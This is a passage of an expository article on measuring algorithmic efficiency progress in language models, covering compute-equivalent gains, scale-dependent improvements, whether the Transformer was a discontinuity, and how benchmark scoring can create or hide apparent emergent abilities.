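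Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was 0.5. The evidence on which case holds is suggestive at best. *β* was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by *β*, so they may have overstated it about ninefold.

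The factor of nine applies to the exponent. If it held for the whole estimate, 2.7× a year would fall to about 1.1×, and the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, since the two values of *β* could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Epoch AI's essay, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, nevertheless calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

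### Removing one component at a time

An experiment avoids Whitfill's problem because the researcher, not the laboratory, decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small modern language model, one at a time, with older or simpler alternatives. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components they tested gave a gain of less than 2×.

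They also tested the improvements together, starting from an LSTM, a type of network widely used for language before the current design, the Transformer. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured combined gain was 7.9×. Some of the improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying the gains from published innovations can greatly exaggerate progress.

The main limitation of this approach is the cost of the experiments. The networks in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and a gain measured at that size may differ in a model thousands of times larger. Old methods are also hard to test fairly, because researchers have spent years learning how to tune the new ones. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data. They extrapolated their results to 2023 compute levels and added some published estimates to reconstruct a gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about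 2.1× a year. The statistical model's estimate of 22,000× is 6.5 times larger.

### Estimates for recent models

Epoch AI's best guess is that the total training compute, including post-training, needed to reach a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but is somewhat reassured that quite different approaches all suggest a rate of several times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of task that AI can complete as a function of training compute and algorithms, and Epoch AI lists its estimate as 3× a year. Another estimate, based on scores combined across many benchmarks, is 6× a year.

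Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get a rate of about 2.5× a year. His main source measures the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test, so his figure is not directly comparable with the others. He used it to model whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research with no additional compute or human researchers. Uncertainty about this rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the model's result, more than all his other inputs together.

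| Source | What it measures | Approach | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Compute for a fixed score | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | Experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks completed | Statistical model | 3× (2× to 40×) |
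| Tadepalli | Mostly inference compute | Pooled estimates | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) |
| Epoch AI | All training of language models | Judgment | 10× (2× to 50×) |

Epoch AI's figure, the highest in the table, is not good evidence of an acceleration because it includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded. The essay also gives reasons to doubt the figure. At 10× a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' designs are not very different. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model, took about the same amount of compute to train, and comparing them suggests a rate of only 2× to 5× a year.

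A tenfold gain that came immediately after the previous best method could be a discontinuity of anywhere from seven months to 3.3 years, depending on which value in Epoch AI's interval is used.

### Progress at the frontier and catching up

Some of the highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up, meaning how soon they match an existing model's capability with less training compute. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Catching up is usually easier, because later developers know the capability is achievable and can learn from the first model's published methods or train on its outputs. It is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress requires estimating what would have happened if someone had scaled up the old methods.

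Epoch AI's list includes a 2025 estimate by Scher of 16× a year, and the same analysis produced a figure of about 60×. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had successively set new lows in training compute. The required compute fell about 2× a year at one level and about 30,000× a year at another. The median across levels was 16×. The 60× figure is an average, with weights that Scher chose by judgment.

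One critic argued that the average depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those two models, the average fell to 44× and the median did not change, so the critic withdrew that claim but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much. Newer models may also score well because developers trained them with particular benchmarks in mind, or because the models reason at length before answering. In one of Scher's comparisons, a newer model used about a tenth of the training compute of a model from 7.5 months earlier and outperformed it, but cost more to use because it produced much longer answers.

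Scher and the critic ended up with similar estimates. Scher's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The critic's forecast for the following year implied a reduction of about 13×, and the critic agreed that 3× was too low for catching up.

This kind of rate is not a suitable trend for measuring the size of a jump at the frontier. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, by the available estimates. Methods had not improved that much in a week. Grok 3 had used a lot of compute to set the record, and a more efficient laboratory happened to release its model next. Using the 60× rate as *r* would also make real advances look small, since a tenfold gain at the frontier would count as less than seven months of progress.

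### Gopher and GPT-3

DeepMind's language model Gopher performed substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-3, and some observers saw a possible discontinuity in training efficiency. OpenAI trained GPT-3 sometime between October 2019 and May 2020, and DeepMind trained Gopher 7 to 14 months later, in December 2020.

A new model should be compared with the trend, not with one earlier model. This answers a skeptic who asked whether progress would be infinitely fast if two people trained models at the same time and one model was better. If Gopher had come out a day before GPT-3, GPT-3 would never have held the record, and Gopher's lead would have been over some older model.

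At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7× a year, ordinary progress over 7 to 14 months would be a gain of 1.8× to 3.2×. Gopher was ahead of the trend only if GPT-3's method would have needed more than that multiple of Gopher's training compute to match it. The difference in scores isn't enough to tell, because it also reflects any difference in the compute that the two laboratories used. The result also depends on whether the models are dated by training or by publication. DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and the trend would give a gain of 4.8× over that time. A gain of 4× would put Gopher between three and ten months ahead of the trend by training date but about two months behind it by publication date. Without a measured gain, Gopher is at most a candidate for a small discontinuity.

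### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4

The figures are better for DeepSeek-V3, which surprised many people by outperforming GPT-4 at programming and mathematics with much less compute. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 about 1.75 years later. The ratio is 5.9. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, the trend predicts a gain of 3.5^1.75, or about 9×. By the formula for converting gains into years,

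ln(5.9) / ln(3.5) − 1.75 ≈ −0.3,

so DeepSeek-V3 was about four months behind the trend.

That calculation treats the two models as equally good. Since DeepSeek-V3 was better, GPT-4's method would have needed more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, and the true gain was probably larger than 5.9×. A gain a full year ahead of the trend would be about 31×, so the difference in quality would have to account for another factor of five in compute.

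Other adjustments would reduce the gain. GPT-4 may have used more training compute than its performance required, because developers sometimes train a model for longer than is efficient to make it cheaper to use. Many people also suspect that DeepSeek trained its model partly on the outputs of other companies' models, in which case some of the saving came from compute those companies had already used.

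The conclusion also depends on the trend assumed. At 2.7× a year, the expected gain is 5.7×, almost exactly the observed ratio. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, the expected gain is 56×, which would put DeepSeek-V3 about a year behind the trend.

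## Why the size of an efficiency gain depends on scale and baseline

When researchers summarize efficiency progress as a rate, such as 2.7× a year, they assume that each gain is a fixed multiplier. A method that halves the compute needed to train a small model would then also halve it for a very large one. Some improvements work this way, but others save little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. The compute-equivalent gain from a single invention can therefore be 8× or several hundred times, depending on the scale at which researchers measure it. The gain also depends on which older method they compare it with and how carefully they tuned that older method.

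### Two loss curves with different slopes

When developers train one kind of network with more and more compute, its loss *L* usually falls along a power law:

*L* − *E* = *A* · *C*^(−*α*).

*C* is training compute, *E* is the floor that the loss approaches, and *A* is a constant. The scaling exponent *α* sets how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. Ten times more compute therefore reduces the loss above the floor by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer.

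Suppose that an old and a new method have the same floor. They reach the same loss when

*A*_old · *C*_old^(−*α*_old) = *A*_new · *C*_new^(−*α*_new).

Solving for *C*_old and dividing by *C*_new gives the compute-equivalent gain:

*C*_old / *C*_new = *k* · *C*_new^(*α*_new/*α*_old − 1), where *k* = (*A*_old/*A*_new)^(1/*α*_old).

If the exponents are equal, the power of *C*_new is zero and the gain is *k* at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. For the LSTM and the Transformer, the power is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The table below uses these exponents and assumes, for illustration, a gain of 10× at 10^18 FLOP.

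| New method's compute (FLOP) | Compute the old method needs (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1.7× |
| 10^18 | 10^19 | 10× |
| 10^20 | 6 × 10^21 | 60× |
| 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 360× |

A researcher who tested the new method at 10^15 FLOP would find it slightly worse than the old one and might abandon it. "A 10× gain" therefore means little without the scale at which it was measured. The scale also depends on which method's compute is used, since the 10× gain in the table corresponds to 10^18 FLOP for the new method but 10^19 FLOP for the old.

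Most estimates of a yearly rate assume equal slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, makes this assumption in its main model. An appendix discusses unequal slopes, but testing for them would require comparable models of very different sizes, and the paper leaves that for future work.

### Scaling up LSTMs and Transformers

The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested in their removal experiments accounted for very little of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. The largest effect, 1.87×, came from moving normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, from after each layer to before it. Replacing AdamW, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters, with an older procedure reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.67, and using an older way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor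 of 1.44. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the adjustments are at each stage of training, made a difference of less than 5%.

Even these figures overstate what each component contributed. The results from reverting four components separately implied a combined 3.55× loss of efficiency, but when the researchers reverted all four together to approximate the 2017 Transformer, they measured a loss of only 1.33×. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit.

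Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9× from moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. They multiplied this by published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into pieces. The result was about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than the estimate they wanted to explain.

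Differences in scale explained most of the gap. The researchers trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093 and far from the LSTM's 0.067, so nearly all the change in slope came with the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. At a lower loss than 5.3, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was already 29×. The fitted curves imply a gain of about 77× at 2017 compute levels and 352× at 2023 levels, which the researchers put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

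Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value grew with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute (*C*) on larger networks, with the number of parameters growing as *C*^0.73 and the data only as *C*^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained the model Chinchilla by a different rule, in which parameters and data grow at similar rates. Gundlach and colleagues assumed DeepMind's loss formula was correct and calculated how much compute the earlier rule wasted. Their equation gives almost no waste at 10^19 FLOP and a factor of 1.2 at 10^20, but 3.7 at the compute of 2023 and about 18 at 10^24.

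Together with 2.6× from improvements that don't depend on scale, these gains make up the estimate of 3,360× for 2012 to 2023. Because the gains multiply, one has to compare their logarithms to see how much each contributed. The two scale-dependent changes account for

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

of the total, and the Transformer alone for 72%. Someone who trained only small models, with about 10^16 FLOP, might have gained as little as 20× from better methods, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have delivered in hardware over ten years.

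The figures for large scales are very long extrapolations. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies more than five orders of magnitude beyond them, and the slopes might change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated their total of 3,360× with the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger than they measured, holding the curves at their measured values at 10^16 FLOP. The results ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the 22,000× of Ho and colleagues, so the experiments can explain the earlier estimate but are not precise enough to confirm or reject it.

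### Weak baselines

A gain may also be large because the old method had poor settings. This could be true of the LSTM, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes.

Comparisons of optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training, show how large this effect can be. Several new optimizers were claimed to train a model twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many of these comparisons used a recipe from GPT-3 in which AdamW's learning rate was far from ideal. Correcting that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast at that size and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the smaller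 model would therefore have overstated the gain at the larger size.

Xin (2026) reports in *Tune the Baseline First* that tuning even reversed the direction of a trend with scale. The new method gradually weakens weight decay, a slight shrinking of the parameters at every step, during training. On a very small model, it reduced compute by a factor of 1.52 when it and the baseline used the same settings, but by only 1.03 after Xin tuned both equally well. The method's lead in prediction accuracy had shrunk as models grew, but after tuning, the lead was much smaller and grew by about 40% over an eightfold increase in model size. This growth may not continue, because Xin trained the larger models only once per setting and even the largest used just 15 million parameters at a time.

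Some optimizers keep their advantage in longer training runs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes one that kept a speedup of 20–30% over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and its lead grew with the length of training. A single comparison at a convenient size is not enough to distinguish such optimizers from those that lose their advantage.

### Exponential progress or none at all

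The choice of reference method can change the measured rate of progress for the same models. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same method but more compute each time. The developer's compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. The rate of progress relative to ordinary Transformers is therefore zero.

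The 63% comes entirely from the difference in slopes. With the exponents measured in the experiments, compute that grows 3.5-fold a year multiplies the gain over the LSTM by 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63, each year, even though nobody has invented anything since the first model. Effective compute measured against an old reference method can therefore keep growing faster than actual compute after research has stopped. This growth depends on growth in actual compute, so a forecaster who attributes it to new ideas and expects it to continue if compute stops growing will be wrong.

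The benefit of mixture-of-experts models probably grows with scale too, so the figure of zero progress depends on a simplification. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that a well-designed mixture-of-experts model would be more than seven times as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at 10^22 FLOP. If that is right, progress measured against ordinary Transformers would be slow but not zero.

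Holding compute fixed avoids part of the problem. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* does this with the larger estimates in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain still came from the switch to the Transformer at the start of the period, so progress after that was much slower than a 13-month doubling time implies.

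Gains from better data may instead shrink as models get larger. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that, at 10^19 FLOP, better datasets reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to also learn from mediocre text. They also think their small runs missed some of the benefits the newer recipes were designed for, such as keeping very large training runs stable. The relative contributions of data and recipes could therefore be quite different at the frontier.

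### Whether the Transformer was a discontinuity

The formula for converting gains into years, ln(*G*)/ln(*r*) minus the years elapsed, gives how far ahead of the trend the Transformer was. The years elapsed are close to zero, because the LSTM in the experiments follows a strong recipe published in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. The table gives the result for each of the three measured or extrapolated gains.

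| Gain over the LSTM | Trend of 6× a year | Trend of 3× a year | Trend of 10× a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9× (loss of 5.3) | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 9 years |
| 29× (lower loss) | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 15 years |
| 77× (2017 compute) | 2.4 years | 4 years | 19 years |

The last row is the relevant one because a jump in 2017 should be measured at the scale people could use in 2017. Its estimates range from 2.4 to 19 years, almost entirely because of the choice of trend.

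AI Impacts' method calls for the rate of progress before 2017. The faster trends of 3× and 6× a year are the wrong ones to use because they come from periods that include the Transformer or follow it, so they already contain the jump they are supposed to measure. As an extreme example, suppose the Transformer had been the only improvement in methods between 2012 and 2023. Its 77× gain, spread evenly over those 11 years, would be 1.48× a year, and at that rate the Transformer would count as an 11-year jump. But the trend before it would have been flat and would never have produced such a gain.

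There is little evidence about that rate. Ho and colleagues found that language models progressed faster after the start of 2017 than before, which suggests that the earlier rate was below their average of 2.7× a year. Removing the Transformer from Gundlach and colleagues' total leaves 9.5× over 11 years (3,360 divided by 352), or roughly 10× a decade, which is 26% a year. Patel and Han's 3.7× from model recipes over six years is nearly the same pace. However, both figures rely heavily on work done after 2017, and the second excludes data. Including data, Patel and Han measured 1.57× a year, which would make the Transformer's gain equal to 9.6 years of progress.

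The Transformer passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold if earlier methods were improving by less than about 54% a year, since 1.54^10 is roughly 77. That seems more likely than not, but the 77× gain is uncertain because it is an extrapolation and is measured against a plain LSTM, which was not necessarily the best alternative available in 2017.

Because the Transformer's slope is steeper than the LSTM's, its efficiency gain over the LSTM grew from 77× at 2017 compute levels to 352× at 2023 levels, or about 29% a year. With the LSTM as the baseline, this was a discontinuity followed by an acceleration, but the later growth disappears if the baseline is the Transformer itself.

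### Christiano and Branwen on the Transformer

Christiano at first declined to count the Transformer as a large jump because he thought its measured effect was too small. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows research on scaling, objected that the effect was small only at small scales. He could think of almost no LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, which he attributed to their poor scaling. In speech-modeling experiments, LSTMs had a scaling exponent of 0.167 and Transformers 0.197. Without the Transformer, he argued, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a GPT-3 built from older networks, seen it fail, and given up. No improved LSTM had appeared to continue the trend.

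Christiano replied that nobody can observe what would have happened, because it depends on what other researchers would have invented. By 2017, many LSTMs already used attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on any earlier word. He described the Transformer as more or less an LSTM with attention, with the LSTM removed. If that is right, the best earlier method was better than a plain LSTM, and the jump was smaller than 77×.

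They also disagreed about what a better slope would mean for the arrival of very powerful AI. Christiano argued that if the old method begins to fail at about the scale researchers are already using, its replacement has only a modest advantage at first. An abrupt change would require researchers to be spending, say, 10^30 FLOP on methods that had stopped improving at 10^25, so that a better method could immediately be worth more than a factor of ten. He did not think the Transformer was such a case. Branwen thought it was a fairly clear example, since LSTMs could not make good use of the compute that was becoming available.

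The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support Branwen's claim about the slopes, but they do not settle how large the jump over LSTMs with attention was. "Attention Is All You Need", the first paper on the Transformer, provides some evidence because it compared the Transformer with the best translation systems of the time. Christiano read its figures as an efficiency gain of about 100× for English to German and 10× for English to French. He said that gains this large surprised him and counted against his view. Another researcher then reworked the figures and got anything from no gain to more than 300×, depending on the calculation, with very different results for the two languages.

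Christiano still expected such jumps to shrink as more people worked on AI. He guessed that by then a small team could gain less than 10× in machine translation, and that the gain would be below 2× for the tasks that matter most by the time AI transforms the economy. For algorithms in general, he guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a log scale, comes from big jumps and 90% from fairly smooth improvement.

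Gundlach and colleagues' results look very different from Christiano's guess. Even the 77× gain available in 2017 is 53% of their total gain for 2012 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale. But Christiano had in mind a wide range of problems, such as scheduling and finding routes through networks, and people examine language modeling partly because it had a famous jump. Language modeling is a clear exception to his guess but provides little evidence about the average across those problems.

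### Byrnes and the cost of matching GPT-2

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that a few large steps explain most of the improvement in how efficiently language models learn. The large steps he names are the Transformer and then the Chinchilla correction, and he estimates that everything else since 2018 has probably contributed less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He counts better data, longer context windows and faster use of the hardware separately. He suggests that the Chinchilla mistake lasted so long because it mattered little until training runs were huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

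Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a more even flow of discoveries in 2025. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×, and guessed that together they come to about 4× a year. On a logarithmic scale, one 10× improvement equals about 13 improvements of 1.2×, so the rare large finds could still account for much of the total. Byrnes doubts the 4× figure. Over seven years it would imply a gain of about 16,000×, and he suspects some of it comes from better hardware or the work of keeping larger clusters of chips running efficiently. Some readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the rate over the whole period.

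Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy put the cost of training it at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, and Byrnes divides it as follows:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
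| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Only the second and fourth rows reduce the number of operations in training, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 40×, or 1.7× a year. The learning algorithms alone improved by 26% a year, which is again 10× a decade. Mistaking the 600× for algorithmic progress would imply that methods had improved by 150% a year.

Byrnes's breakdown is a guess, offered only to show that his account could fit the total, and other combinations would fit equally well. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, though one of that paper's authors replied that it covers only the period up to 2023. The same commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher reached a given score on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute of two later families of models, and that nothing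 in the published method obviously explained the difference. Byrnes thought DeepMind's data might explain it, since Gopher had trained on roughly twenty times as much text from books. Another commenter argued that small experiments could miss improvements that matter only at large scale, which would make Byrnes's factor of ten too low.

Byrnes thinks the record shows that researchers get close to the best possible efficiency fairly soon after adopting a new approach, and that small gains accumulated over a long time matter less than people assume. Christiano holds a similar view and expects gradual progress. Byrnes expects a completely new approach to replace language models one day, and if people quickly get most of its benefits, the change will be sudden.

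### When no amount of compute is enough

All of these calculations assume that the old method could eventually match the new one. If the old method stops improving before then, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as undefined, or say informally that the old method would need "infinite" compute.

Suppose the old method's loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.1 and a floor of 2.5, while the new method has a lower floor. The old method needs ten billion times as much compute to get from 2.6 to 2.51, because the distance to the floor shrinks tenfold and 10^(1/0.1) is 10^10. A researcher who compares the methods at a loss of 2.6 may therefore report a modest gain, while one who compares them at 2.51 may report an enormous one. At 2.4 the gain can't be calculated, because no amount of compute gets the old method that low.

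Yudkowsky guessed that methods that predate the Transformer, even scaled up to the size of OpenAI's first GPT model, would either have failed or leveled off. The LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained were still improving along a power law, but the largest had about 20 million parameters, well short of the 100 million at which Branwen thought LSTMs began to fail. The experiments therefore don't show whether the Transformer's efficiency gain at the scale of a modern model is very large or unbounded.

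Ordinary progress under a new method can also be an enormous gain over the old one. Suppose each doubling of compute under a new approach improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A laboratory that then used ten times as much compute would raise its effective compute about ten-billion-fold by the old standard. Measured against the new approach, the gain would be tenfold and would come entirely from using more compute.

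An unbounded efficiency gain converts into an infinite number of years, which is not a useful measure. AI Impacts excluded a metric's first rise above zero for the same reason. The field would not be infinitely far ahead of schedule, because the earlier trend included new methods as well as more compute for the old ones. A researcher can still compare the two methods at equal compute and estimate how many years the best available performance would have taken to improve by that much. If the best loss at that compute budget had been falling by 0.1 a year and the new method lowered it by 0.4 at once, the jump was four years, even though the old method could not have reached the new loss with any amount of compute.

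## Why raw benchmark scores exaggerate or hide jumps

Companies rarely publish the training loss of their best models, so outsiders who want to compare two methods at equal compute mostly rely on benchmark scores. The same gain in capability can raise the score on one benchmark by 40 points and on another by less than 10.

### The S-curve

A score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it flattens out at both ends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models this with an S-shaped curve:

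score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, not its training compute. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope *α* is large when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one can then do most of the others. The paper estimates that the leading models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year.

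Suppose two benchmarks both have an *α* of 4, one is 1.1 units easier than the other, and capability rises by exactly 0.55 every year.

| Year | Harder benchmark | Easier benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 99.9% |

Each year adds 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 to *α*(*C* − *D*). Between the second and third years, it goes from −2.2 to 0 on the harder benchmark, so the score rises from 10% to 50%. On the easier benchmark, it goes from 2.2 to 4.4, and the score rises only from 90% to 99%.

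On the harder benchmark, a gain of 9 points is followed by one of 40, so AI Impacts' formula would give a discontinuity of 40/9 − 1, or about 3.4 years, even though capability had stayed on its trend. The easier benchmark would hide a real jump. If the models had made two years of progress in the third year instead of one, their score would have been 99.9% instead of 99%, a difference of about two questions on a 200-question test.

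Solving the equation for capability removes the distortion:

gain in *C* = [ln(*s*₂ / (1 − *s*₂)) − ln(*s*₁ / (1 − *s*₁))] / *α*,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the old and new scores. This requires a value for *α*, which researchers estimate by fitting many models and benchmarks together. With an *α* of 2, the rise from 10% to 50% would be worth two years of progress instead of one. The correction also magnifies luck near the ends of the scale. At an *α* of 4, going from 99% to 99.5% counts as four months of progress, and on a 200-question test that is one more correct answer.

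Real benchmarks often have narrower limits than 0% and 100%. Guessing yields about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

A large jump in score is good evidence that a model can do tasks its predecessors could not, but it is a poor measure of how much capability improved. A small rise near the bottom or top of a benchmark's scale is weak evidence that capability barely improved.

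### Emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly as developers scale them up. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores stay close to chance up to some amount of training compute and then rise well above chance. GPT-3 models scored near zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than chance, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

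The flat part of such a curve is easy to misread. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, passed the test after an increase in compute from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Emergence in this sense is a sharp rise in performance as compute increases, whereas a discontinuity is a sharp rise over time. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years. An ability that develops over that tenfold range would appear gradually if laboratories released models of every size within it, and abruptly if they skipped the intermediate sizes.

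### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues noticed that the scoring rule might be hiding gradual improvement. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still close to random.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this into a general objection. Suppose an answer consists of *L* digits, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*^*L*. Since the loss per digit is −ln *p*, this equals exp(−*L* × loss), so a slow, steady fall in loss can produce a steep rise in accuracy. For ten-digit answers:

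| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

The middle column rises by one digit at a time, while more than two-thirds of the gain in the last column comes in the final step. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the second row would probably score zero and seem to have no ability.

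Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 and its successors with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but wrote many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench involved one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the output matches the right answer exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Finally, they produced artificial "emergence" in networks that reconstruct images by counting an image as a success only when its error fell below a cutoff.

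These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created every reported one. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. They add that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would probably look emergent by chance. Its 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make 88,000 combinations.

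All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account. The last column of the table may matter most to someone who wants to know when a system becomes useful, while the middle column is more useful for a forecaster who wants early warning.

### BIG-Bench's measure of breakthroughness

BIG-Bench has a formula for how suddenly performance on a task improves, called "breakthroughness", which Schaeffer and colleagues use under the name "emergence score". One arranges the models from smallest to largest and writes *y*ᵢ for the score of the *i*-th:

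breakthroughness = *s* · (max *y* − min *y*) / √median((*y*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ₋₁)²).

The sign *s* is +1 if the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one, and −1 if it is smaller. The rest of the formula divides the range of scores by the typical score difference between neighboring models.

Scores of 25, 33, 41, 49, 57 and 65 have a range of 40 and a typical step of 8, so their breakthroughness is 5. Scores of 25, 26, 25, 26, 27 and 65 have the same range but a typical step of only 1, so their breakthroughness is 40. The formula uses the median step, so the single 38-point step doesn't affect the denominator. A high value therefore indicates a task on which one or two increases in model size raised the score a lot and the rest changed it little.

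The formula cannot distinguish a sudden gain in ability from a harsh scoring rule. In the table of ten-digit answers, the same five models have a breakthroughness of 4 when scored by correct digits and 6 when scored by correct answers. The formula also does not account for how far apart the models are in size, so a hundredfold gap between neighboring models counts the same as a twofold gap. If most of the scores are exactly zero, the typical step can be zero, which leaves the formula undefined. Schaeffer and colleagues treated a high value only as a hint and checked their result against abilities labeled by hand.

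### Jumps that survive a change of metric

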